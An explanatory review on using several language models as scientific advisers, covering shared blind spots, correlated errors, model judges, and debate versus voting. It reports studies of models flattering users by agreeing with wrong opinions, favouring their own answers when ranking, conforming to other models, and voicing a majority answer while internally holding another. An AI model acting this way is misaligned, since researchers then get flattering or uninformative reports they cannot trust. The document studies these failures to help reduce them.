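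Bisht and colleagues compared ten hypotheses from one model with one hypothesis from each of ten models. Using ten models raised the effective number of hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 for the biology papers. The number rose for every paper, so the gain is real, but it is smaller than one would expect from ten separate advisers. However, ten is not a realistic ceiling, since even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 in materials and 7.4 in biology. Ten calls to ten models need not cost much more than ten calls to one, so a laboratory may as well use ten models for the small gain in variety.

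### What the similarity score can miss

Embedding similarity reflects topic and wording as well as ideas. "Doping raises the conductivity" and "doping lowers the conductivity" share nearly all their words, and an embedding may place them close together even though no result could confirm both. In the faulty ceramic, "resistance at the grain boundaries explains the shortfall" and "resistance at the electrode contacts explains the shortfall" would probably also score as similar, yet they need different experiments. Bisht and colleagues checked that their embedding model could tell papers apart. New hypotheses about different papers had an average similarity of only 0.39 in materials and 0.30 in biology. The measure is therefore not broken, but this check does not show whether similar hypotheses share an idea or only a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection to the earlier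 hivemind study.

Comparing one model with several is more reliable because the topic is the same on both sides, but style can still distort the result. Models that wrote longer hypotheses also repeated themselves more closely, with a correlation of about 0.7 between length and similarity within a model. If a model's habits of phrasing make its own answers more similar, some of the extra variety in a panel is only in the wording, and the gain in ideas is even smaller than the measured gain.

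An average can also hide the proposal a laboratory most wants. If nine models give the same hypothesis and a tenth gives a completely unrelated one, the Vendi score of the list is only 1.4, even though the tenth hypothesis might be correct.

The instructions probably narrowed the answers too. They required each hypothesis to address a gap or open question identified in the paper, and there are usually only a few of these. A researcher with an unexplained measurement asks a more open question. That researcher might also ask one model for ten different explanations in a single reply, which would let the model avoid repeating itself. The models in the experiment could not do this. Developers have also released newer models since, and the figures may not apply to them.

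### Nearly 7,000 scientists rate the models' ideas

Bisht and colleagues had no human judges. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, turned to the scientists who knew each problem best because they had recently written a paper on it. The team collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about two thirds of them in biology and the rest in medicine, social science and chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the scientists' own hypotheses from each preprint, and the team discarded any background that gave those hypotheses away. Then 26 models from eight developers proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and two were "deep research" agents that search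 the web. None of the 26 came from Anthropic, and four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI.

Each author received five of the hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Authors also rated their own willingness to adopt them. The team received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. It had picked the five most distinguishable hypotheses for each paper, so the ratings describe a deliberately varied selection rather than a model's typical output.

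The chat models' hypotheses for a given paper were very similar to each other, a pattern Bao and colleagues also call a hivemind. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from the chat models', from the human authors' and from one another. When the team mapped the ideas in two and three dimensions, those from the reasoning models covered a wider area. It remained unclear whether they ranged as widely as the human authors' ideas.

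Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, no relationship or no difference, and every model proposed them even less often, including the agents with web access. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes them. If every model names a cause, a laboratory's list of rival hypotheses will lack the possibility that the suspected cause does nothing, for instance that the grain boundaries make no difference to conductivity. A panel of models is unlikely to supply this hypothesis, because all its members tend to leave it out, but the researcher can add it by hand.

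In both the study and the hivemind experiment, the developer's name was a poor guide to how different two advisers would be. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company are more alike, and in Bisht and colleagues' data a shared developer made a difference of only 0.02.

The two studies seem to conflict on reasoning models, since Bisht and colleagues' panel included models that can reason and still converged. But they had set the reasoning effort to low for nine of the 12 models in the biology half and for six in the materials half. Their models also read the whole paper, while Bao and colleagues' models saw only the puzzle and its background. Both results could hold, because reasoning may widen the range of ideas while low effort or a narrow question may reduce it again. Running the same models on the same papers at low and high effort would test this directly.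 Until then, a laboratory choosing a panel has some reason to prefer reasoning models, but no figure for how many extra ideas they bring.

The scientists' own preferences matter because a laboratory may ask experts to choose from a panel's list. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and more feasible but less novel. Vanity may explain some of this, but they had also done the research and knew how it turned out, so they may have had good reason to think a similar idea was true. When they decided whether they would adopt an idea, probability counted about two and a half times as much as novelty. Highly cited scientists adopted fewer of the models' ideas, even though they rated the quality much as others did. The models' ideas in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. An unfamiliar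 idea suggested by only one model therefore starts at a disadvantage with human judges, however good it is.

### Can models judge the list?

Bao and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same rating instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and urging them to use the extremes barely helped.

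A model that scores ideas poorly might still be able to pick the better of two, so the team also tested 5,000 pairs, each rated by one scientist. When the team derived a winner from the models' separate scores, the models matched the scientist's choice on novelty only 30% to 43% of the time. This is worse than chance, probably because tied scores produce no winner. When asked directly which idea was better, the models matched 53% to 61% of choices on novelty and 60% or 61% on probability. Two human reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on 61% of pairs, so the best direct answers were close to the level of human agreement, a better result than the paper's main text suggests. But the models had a serious fault as judges, because their choices changed when the team reworded the question in logically equivalent ways.

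Training a model on the scientists' ratings helped more. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, and the biology version reached 69% on novelty and 67% on probability. It presumably learned the scientists' tastes, including their preference for ideas like their own, along with their expertise.

Other studies have found better agreement between models and experts. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals from nine systems. The three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, while the two experts correlated with each other at 0.56. Comparing these figures slightly overstates how well the models do relative to a human expert, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's and therefore easier to match. If the two experts' scores were equally spread out, a judge that correlated with their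 average at 0.55 would correlate with a single expert at about 0.49. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that model judges matched two annotators' choices in 77% of comparisons on likely impact and 72% on originality. With about 60 comparisons for each, these figures could easily be ten points too high or too low.

The type of choice may explain the gap. Proposals from nine systems probably vary a lot in quality, and telling good from bad is easier than ranking. Bao and colleagues' study required ranking five reasonable answers to the same puzzle, and a laboratory choosing from a panel's shortlist also has to rank reasonable answers.

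Asking a second model to confirm the first judge's verdict may not add much. In *HypoKG* (2026), model judges from different developers scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses, and their scores correlated at 0.78, well above any of the correlations with experts reported earlier. The studies used different material, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with Bao and colleagues' suspicion that agreement between model judges reflects shared assumptions more than shared standards.

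### When two models make the same mistake

Similar ideas can all be good, so researchers need questions with known answers to study shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: Helm, with 71 models, and one run by Hugging Face, with 349. Good models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The models chose the same one 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

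More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, the regression implies that two models from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both were of average accuracy, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added about five points, a shared company almost seven and a shared architecture almost eight. A laboratory naturally picks the best models it can get for its panel, and on this evidence their mistakes also coincide most.

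Part of this has innocent explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would also choose the same one more than a third of the time. A faulty answer key could by itself produce the link between accuracy and shared errors, because the good models would all give the correct answer and all be marked as making the same mistake. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize widely used science benchmarks for containing wrong answers marked as right.

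On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Whatever the reason, a researcher who put both on a panel would in effect be consulting one adviser twice, and could not tell this from the models' names.

Song and colleagues wrote a benchmark closer to laboratory work, with 1,125 questions from 43 kinds of research task in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They compared leading models from four developers: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics the models did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations above 0.8 for every pair. That alone is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because models with different weaknesses would also all do better on easier tasks.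 A set of 22 questions on how to synthesise metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metals and organic molecules, gives stronger evidence. All four models scored fairly well, but on four of the questions they made the same mistake, so a vote among them could not have corrected it.

Song and colleagues also put together a set of 86 questions on which the leading models made the most mistakes. Those models scored badly on it, as expected, but GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer and costs 12 times as much, correctly answered nine questions that every other model got wrong. The comparison favored GPT-5 Pro because the team had chosen the questions for other models' failures. Even so, on those nine questions GPT-5 Pro alone was more useful than a panel of the cheaper models.

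The same study also provides the best argument for using several models. Song and colleagues had models run eight simulated research projects, such as searching 1.37 million metal compounds for those with the most easily distorted electron clouds, and no model was best at all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the fastest and most reliable at that search. DeepSeek-R1 covered the widest range of compounds when the goal was to balance this property against another. GPT-4o was the best at planning the synthesis of molecules, ahead of its successors. A researcher cannot know in advance which model suits a new problem, so consulting several reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one.

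In multiple-choice tests, a model's preference for certain answer letters can look like shared ignorance. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. Apart from differences in the models' overall accuracy, the strongest pattern was that questions with the same correct letter tended to be answered right or wrong together. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted only questions that a model got right in all four arrangements, a marginal pattern remained, and it came mainly from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. Ali was testing whether gaps in knowledge cause groups of questions to be missed together, while Kim and colleagues were testing whether models choose the same wrong answer,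 so Ali's result does not refute theirs. But it is a reason to give more weight to errors in open answers, which have no answer letters.

### How many advisers is a panel worth?

If advisers give numbers, such as the probability that an experiment will succeed, one can calculate how much their errors overlap and what the overlap costs. Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity. Each has an error that averages zero and has variance v (the average squared error), and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is nv + n(n − 1)rv, because there are n variances and n(n − 1) terms for pairs. Averaging the estimates divides this by n², which leaves v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent advisers would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

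m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The panel is worth all n advisers when r = 0 and one when r = 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it, so at r = 0.5 a thousand advisers are worth less than two.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, for the probability of each of 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.77. Some models may have seen outcomes in their training data, but r was 0.78 without the 154 questions where this looked likely. At r = 0.77, three advisers are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro quotes a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at r = 0.2 three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent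 ones.

The formula assumes that all advisers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the researcher takes a plain average. It also assumes that the errors average out to zero, but all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their estimates would not remove the part of this bias that they share.

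A more serious problem is that every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. If two forecasters who know nothing each name a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random numbers a variance of about 0.083. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, which is close to the three models' 0.77. So most of the 0.77 could come from the unpredictability of events rather than from the models' shared mistakes in judgment. To show that models' errors overlap more than people's do, one would have to calculate the same statistic for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

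About half of the models' error was avoidable in principle, however, since their squared error on these questions was 0.16 to 0.18 and the Metaculus community's was 0.084. The human forecasters may have had newer information, because they could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only the question's title and background. The shared tendency to overestimate is better evidence of a common weakness than the correlation is.

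The formula also does not apply to a list of hypotheses, because it describes how much an average improves, and hypotheses are not averaged. A panel whose numerical forecasts are worth 1.2 advisers could still produce a valuable extra hypothesis, and variety in a panel's ideas does not rule out a shared bias in its forecasts.

### A vote among fifteen models

Voting succeeds if the majority beats the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The subject is far from laboratory science, but the arithmetic of voting is the same. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

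Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help and that the panel "knows" far more than any vote can recover. The average model scored 74.6%, so the vote beat a randomly chosen member by almost ten points, and only four of the 15 models did better than the vote. A researcher who does not know which model is best would be wise to take the majority answer. But the eleven weaker models outvoted the four strong ones whenever they agreed on an error, and a panel of the top four might have done better.

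Chance alone could produce the 98.4%, so it is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Each question had four options. If 15 people guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss the right option is 0.75 to the power of 15, or 1.3%, so at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. For the same reason, a laboratory can't judge a panel by whether the true explanation was somewhere on its list without knowing how long the list was and how many plausible explanations there were.

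### Where shared blind spots come from

The most obvious reason for models to share errors is that developers train them on much of the same public text. Spiro offers a little evidence for this explanation. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' errors varied across topics in much the same pattern as the models' errors do now, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned people's misjudgements from their writing, along with the facts. But the comparison covers only five topics and its p-value is 0.053, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

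Some of the similarity between models' answers may come from the question itself, since a dozen specialists who read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison with humans, by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. This makes it unlikely that the questions explain all of the similarity, although the tasks in that study were creative rather than scientific.

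The shortage of null hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' data fits the idea that models miss what journals leave out. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment showing that unpublished failures can help with prediction. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, not a language model, on unpublished failed attempts at synthesis, and it chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite crystals better than experienced chemists did. The experiment did not test whether giving such failures to language models would also make their hypotheses more varied.

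The gap may be growing. Bao and colleagues examined almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share of abstracts reporting no null result had been falling, but rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in publishing. If they are right, future models will be trained on a literature in which earlier models helped make null results rarer.

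Like Kirk and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024), whom Kim and colleagues cite, found evidence that preference training (on human raters' choices) narrows a single model's output. The model's answers varied less than the text it had learned from, and less still after preference training. Such training would make different developers' models agree only if it narrowed them all towards the same answers. Bisht and colleagues suspect that it does, but their experiment cannot test this because it included no versions of the models from before preference training. They say only that their result is consistent with the idea.

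Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, could also spread a blind spot. In a 2026 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues describe, a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's general tendency only from number sequences the teacher had written. Nobody reading the sequences would have noticed the tendency. This could affect a whole panel only if the developers trained on each other's models or on a common source, and they mostly keep such details private.

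Of these causes, shared literature seems the most likely to be the main one. Each developer runs its own preference training and chooses its own sources for distillation. If either were the main cause, we would expect models from the same developer to be clearly more alike than models from different developers, but Bisht and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both saw little of this. The argument is indirect, and it would fail if raters at every company had similar tastes.

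### Making the advisers more different

If shared material is the problem, a laboratory could give each model different papers, tools or instructions. In the comparisons of ideas above, the researchers sent every model the same material to keep the comparison fair, so their results describe the least varied way to use a panel. Ali found a hint that shared material matters, though only within single models. When a model answered a whole set of questions after the same few worked examples, its answers tended to be right or wrong together, which did not happen when it drew each answer independently. A laboratory that sends the same background note to four models may create a similar link between them.

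Web search has helped little so far. The two deep research agents that Bao and colleagues tested, from OpenAI and Alibaba, could search the web freely and still rarely proposed a null hypothesis. Both searched a published literature that contains few null results. Search tools would probably help more if each model had access to a different collection, including the laboratory's own records of what failed, since no developer could have trained on those.

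Changing the instructions takes fewer resources. In *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), four models each proposed ideas for three papers, starting from each of five scientific laws in turn and then once with no law, which made 72 ideas. Four model judges and three human experts scored them. The design tests whether starting from a law improves a model's ideas. It does not test a panel in which each model has its own law, because every model received all five. Personas are another option, but Bao and colleagues tried them only on model judges. Adding a scientist's own ideas to the judges' instructions brought small gains and sometimes made judgements of novelty worse.

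Bisht and colleagues direct most of their proposals at developers. They want a public register of AI-generated hypotheses, including those that fail, so that later models can learn from the failures and developers can reward models for suggesting hypotheses that others have not. They also mention newer preference-training methods that try to reproduce the full spread of raters' opinions instead of the most popular one. Without waiting for these changes, a laboratory could run a small trial using a past problem whose answer it never published. It could send every model the same material in one round and different material in another, then compare how many distinct experiments the models propose in each round.

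## Experiments on discussion: giving way to other models or to the researcher

Models that can read one another's answers, or that know what the researcher believes, can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Agreeing with other models in this way is conformity, and agreeing with the researcher is sycophancy. A third problem is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text when it ranks several proposals. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately.

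### Deference to the researcher

Researchers usually test sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion attached, such as "I believe the answer is X". The neutral version is necessary because a model that can't answer the question correctly will sometimes choose X even without the opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models from seven families agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

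In another version, the researcher waits until the model has answered and then asks "Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment called FlipFlop, in which such challenges lowered the performance of all ten models. The challenge contains no information about the subject, so a model with good reasons for its answer should rarely change it. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) applies both methods to science questions, with misleading remarks in a single message or over several turns, and scores how well a model resists them.

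In mathematics, the experimenter can hide the wrong opinion in the task itself. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove false theorems, and says that earlier benchmarks consistently found frontier models prone to sycophancy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents MathArena, an evaluation platform that uses a similar test. A model judge awards two points if the answer explicitly says that the statement is false, and one if it neither says so nor fully accepts the statement. The quality of the attempted proof doesn't count. Researchers can easily give a model a false premise by accident, because a question like "Why do the grain boundaries reduce the conductivity so much?" assumes that they do.

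In these tests, models may be deferring to the user in particular, or they may follow any claim in the prompt, whoever made it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by attributing the same wrong answer either to the user or to another source. It also has the user and the source back different wrong answers, and considers what happens when the user can no longer see the reply. If models defer only to the user, a laboratory can solve the problem by withholding its opinion, but if they defer to any confident claim, it also has to check the background note for a supervisor's hunch or a theory favoured in a review article.

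The wording of a prompt also affects sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy* cites research in which statements caused more sycophancy than questions, and confident first-person statements caused the most. Rephrasing the statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions against it. So "What could explain the low conductivity?" is a safer prompt than "I'm fairly sure it's the grain boundaries, but be critical." In another study the paper cites, a user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference.

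All these tests use questions with known answers, but the cause of an unexplained measurement is unknown. A laboratory could still run the comparison by asking the question ten times with its suspicion included and ten times without, then counting how often the suspected cause is listed first in each set.

### A preference for one's own text

Self-preference matters when a member of the panel also ranks the panel's proposals. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model favoured its own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. Comparing judges on the same answer is important, since a good model may rank its own work highly on merit. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that cruder comparisons confuse self-preference with quality. It also studies a related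 bias, in which a judge favours other models from its own family.

The bias varies widely between models. On a set of general questions, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90%, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Hiding the models' names does not reliably remove the bias. In the same study, large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when the real names were shown, and small models did the opposite. Some models can apparently recognise their own style, or prefer what is familiar. It seems safer not to let any model rank its own proposals, although a model may still favour proposals from others in its family.

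### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study from MIT and Google Brain, made multi-round debate popular. It mostly used three copies of the same model, the one behind ChatGPT, so it tested a multi-agent system rather than a panel. Each copy first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The experimenter can repeat this step for any number of rounds, and the copies nearly always end up with the same answer.

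In one problem, a chest held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and another counted 595, the correct total. After reading the second solution, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but made a new mistake and arrived at 560. In the next round it accepted 595. Debate works best on problems like this, because anyone who reads the correct solution can check each line.

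On six-number arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67% right, a majority vote among three copies 69%, and debate 82%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The arithmetic gain over voting is convincing, but the four-point gain in school mathematics is within the margin of error. Du and colleagues did not report comparing debate with a vote on the tests of factual knowledge, so part of the gain there (from 64% to 71% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam) may come from having three answers instead of one. They also noticed that the copies were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

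### Debate against a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a plain vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The debates took several forms: every copy read every other copy's answers, each copy read only some of them, or a central copy combined them. With Qwen, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

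The arithmetic benchmark makes debate look a little worse in these averages than it was. On that benchmark, five Qwen copies got 99% by voting and only 76% after two rounds of debate in which each copy read all the others' answers. Without it, Qwen's two methods are level, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate, though Llama's vote still leads by about two and a half points. Overall, debate did not reliably improve on voting, and it occasionally lowered accuracy a lot.

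Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why. Each copy's belief can be compared to an urn of ten balls, seven labelled "grain boundaries" and three labelled "electrode contacts". To answer, the copy draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads the others' answers and adds one matching ball for each. If the other urns hold the same mixture, on average 70% of the added balls will be labelled "grain boundaries", so the expected share stays at 70%, though it may drift up or down in a particular debate. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The measured accuracy of the individual copies was indeed roughly flat from round to round.

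Debate can make a later majority vote less accurate even when each model's own accuracy stays the same. If three copies of a model are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If debate leads them all to repeat one copy's answer, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 70% too.

The theory's weakness is that its copies only count answers and never read arguments, so it rules out by assumption what debate is meant to do, which is to change answers through argument. It is best read as a description of what happens when arguments have no effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer. That proof is of little help to a researcher, who does not know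 which starting answer is correct.

Choi and colleagues tried to make the debate favour correct answers. In one variant, a copy keeps its answer if it agreed with the previous round's majority. In another, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average from around 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. When the experimenters used the known solutions to freeze every correct answer as soon as it appeared, the average rose to about 83%. So the right answer often appeared during the debates, but the copies had no good way to recognise it.

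### Do different models debate better?

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, but in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed three older, small models from different developers: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested ten groups of three on 100 questions per task, repeated with five random seeds, and compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate.

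After debate, all ten groups did worse on common-sense questions. Seven did worse on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals had the largest fall, from 40% to 28%. Six improved on school mathematics. The only full panel, with one model from each developer, did better than the paper's title suggests, losing about a point on common sense but gaining 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on mathematics. However, as in the Colombian law test, the best single model beat the panel's vote. Here that model was GPT-4o-mini, which did better than the panel on every task, both before and after debate.

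| Group | Task | Vote before debate | Vote after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ChatGPT copies (Du) | Arithmetic | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| 3 ChatGPT copies (Du) | School mathematics | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 Qwen copies (Choi) | Seven benchmarks | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| 5 Llama copies (Choi) | Seven benchmarks | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| 3 different models (Wynn) | Common sense | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 different models (Wynn) | MMLU | 57.8% | 63.4% |
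| 3 different models (Wynn) | School mathematics | 86.8% | 90.2% |

Wynn and colleagues also counted individual changes of answer and found more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group had given it.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

A small calculation shows why such changes matter to someone reading the result. Suppose the faulty ceramic has only two possible explanations, the grain boundaries and the electrode contacts, and they are equally likely at first. Three models answer privately. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two answers name the grain boundaries and one names the contacts.

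If the grain boundaries are the cause, the probability of these three answers is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If the contacts are the cause, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The answers are 2.3 times as probable in the first case, so the probability that the grain boundaries are the cause is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%. This is the same as with a single opinion, because one vote for and one vote against cancel out.

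Now suppose the models see each other's answers, and the dissenter switches to the majority's explanation. If it always joins a majority, it would have switched whichever explanation of the ceramic's fault was right, so the probability that the majority is right stays at 70%. A researcher who treated the unanimous result as three independent votes would count the majority's two opinions again and calculate 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 93%.

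The switch is informative only if its probability depends on whether the majority is right. Suppose one of the majority points to a measurement in the background papers that the dissenter had overlooked, and the dissenter checks it. It might then give in 80% of the time when the majority is right and 40% of the time when the majority is wrong. A switch would then raise the probability that the grain boundaries are to blame from 70% to 82%. If the dissenter reads the argument and still refuses, the probability falls to 44%, so its refusal deserves as much attention as its agreement. The overlap of errors measured in the earlier comparisons means that the probability after the first vote should be below 70%, but it doesn't make the second vote more informative.

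### What makes a model switch

In real debates the majority usually wins. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three models. When a group that had split 2–1 became unanimous, it settled on the original majority answer on 73% to 83% of questions, depending on the model. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the models only reflected on their own answers. Most of the agreement therefore came from reading what the others wrote. Nearly all of the changes happened early.

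Following the majority is often sensible, since majorities are often right, but experimenters want to know whether a model yields to arguments or to the number of models that disagree with it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) let GPT-4o reconsider its answers without seeing any others, and it changed 37% of them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 39% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An experiment without this control would have attributed all these changes to the other models' influence. The study then took only the answers that GPT-4o had kept and showed it what its peers had answered, without their reasons. It switched to a peer's answer 29% of the time, and arguments can't have caused those switches.

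A model can also switch its answer without switching the fact it represents internally. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", which require working out an unstated intermediate fact (Spain). They then used a method that translates internal activations into words to see which country the model represented. Models that had given in to a unanimous majority often still represented their original country while stating the majority's capital. This happened in all four models, in 25% to 43% of cases when the model's earlier answer was hidden from it. Models can therefore agree less than their answers suggest, although representing a fact is not quite the same as believing it.

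Models do sometimes change their answers after an exchange of arguments. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined discussions between two models, which were copies of one model, members of one family, or models from different families. The models changed their answer in only 4% to 5% of turns, mostly after strongly agreeing with the other model's objection. After such a concession, copies and models from one family always changed their answer. Models from different families did so 55% of the time and otherwise kept their answer despite accepting the criticism. The study was observational, so it can't show that the objections caused the changes.

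*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced one of the first benchmarks of conformity among models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) later varied the identity of the majority by assigning models to social groups. It reports that conformity also depends on this identity, with models trusting their own group more. A panel that labels each answer with the name of the model's developer may therefore reach a different consensus from one that hides the names.

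### When people join the discussion

In *Knowledge Is More Than Performance*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) gave medical exam questions to models and medical students, let them talk, and had them answer again. The model groups were pairs and a trio drawn from OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, which are stronger than the models used in most debate studies.

| Group | Member | Before | After |
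|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Better | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| | Worse | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Three models | Best | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| | Middle | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| | Worst | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Three students | Best | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| Student and GPT-4 Turbo | Better | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| | Worse | 52.7% | 81.3% |

In groups made up only of models, the best member became less accurate after discussion, which is the decline reported in the paper's abstract. The average member of the trio improved, from 76.1% to 78.8%, as one would expect if all members drift towards a common answer. In the human groups, even the best member scored higher after talking than before. Students who answered twice without talking hardly changed.

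Sheffer and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the members' knowledge complemented each other. They estimated each member's confidence (for models, how often five repeated answers matched) and calculated how much the best member could gain by deferring to the others at exactly the right confidence levels. The potential gain was 0.3 percentage points for the model pairs, 0.7 for the model trio, 3.6 for the student trios and 7.3 for the mixed pairs. When a lone dissenting student was very confident, that student was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the other two. A lone dissenting model was not significantly more accurate than the other two at any confidence level.

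This fits the evidence that models share errors before they talk, and it is the best explanation available for why their discussions achieve so little. It may be incomplete, however. The best students gained 5.0 points, more than the 3.6 that perfect deference would have brought, so they probably also worked out answers together that nobody had at the start. The comparison with mixed pairs is also uneven, because those pairs used an older model and the students chose which questions to discuss. The result is still encouraging for a laboratory, because the researcher is the member of the discussion most likely to know something the models don't.

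### Where discussion helps

If shared knowledge is the problem, discussion should work better when the models start with different facts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives each forecasting agent a common set of documents and some that no other agent has. The agents make forecasts, exchange them along with their reasons, and then forecast again. In the ceramic case, one model might receive the firing records and another the electrical measurements.

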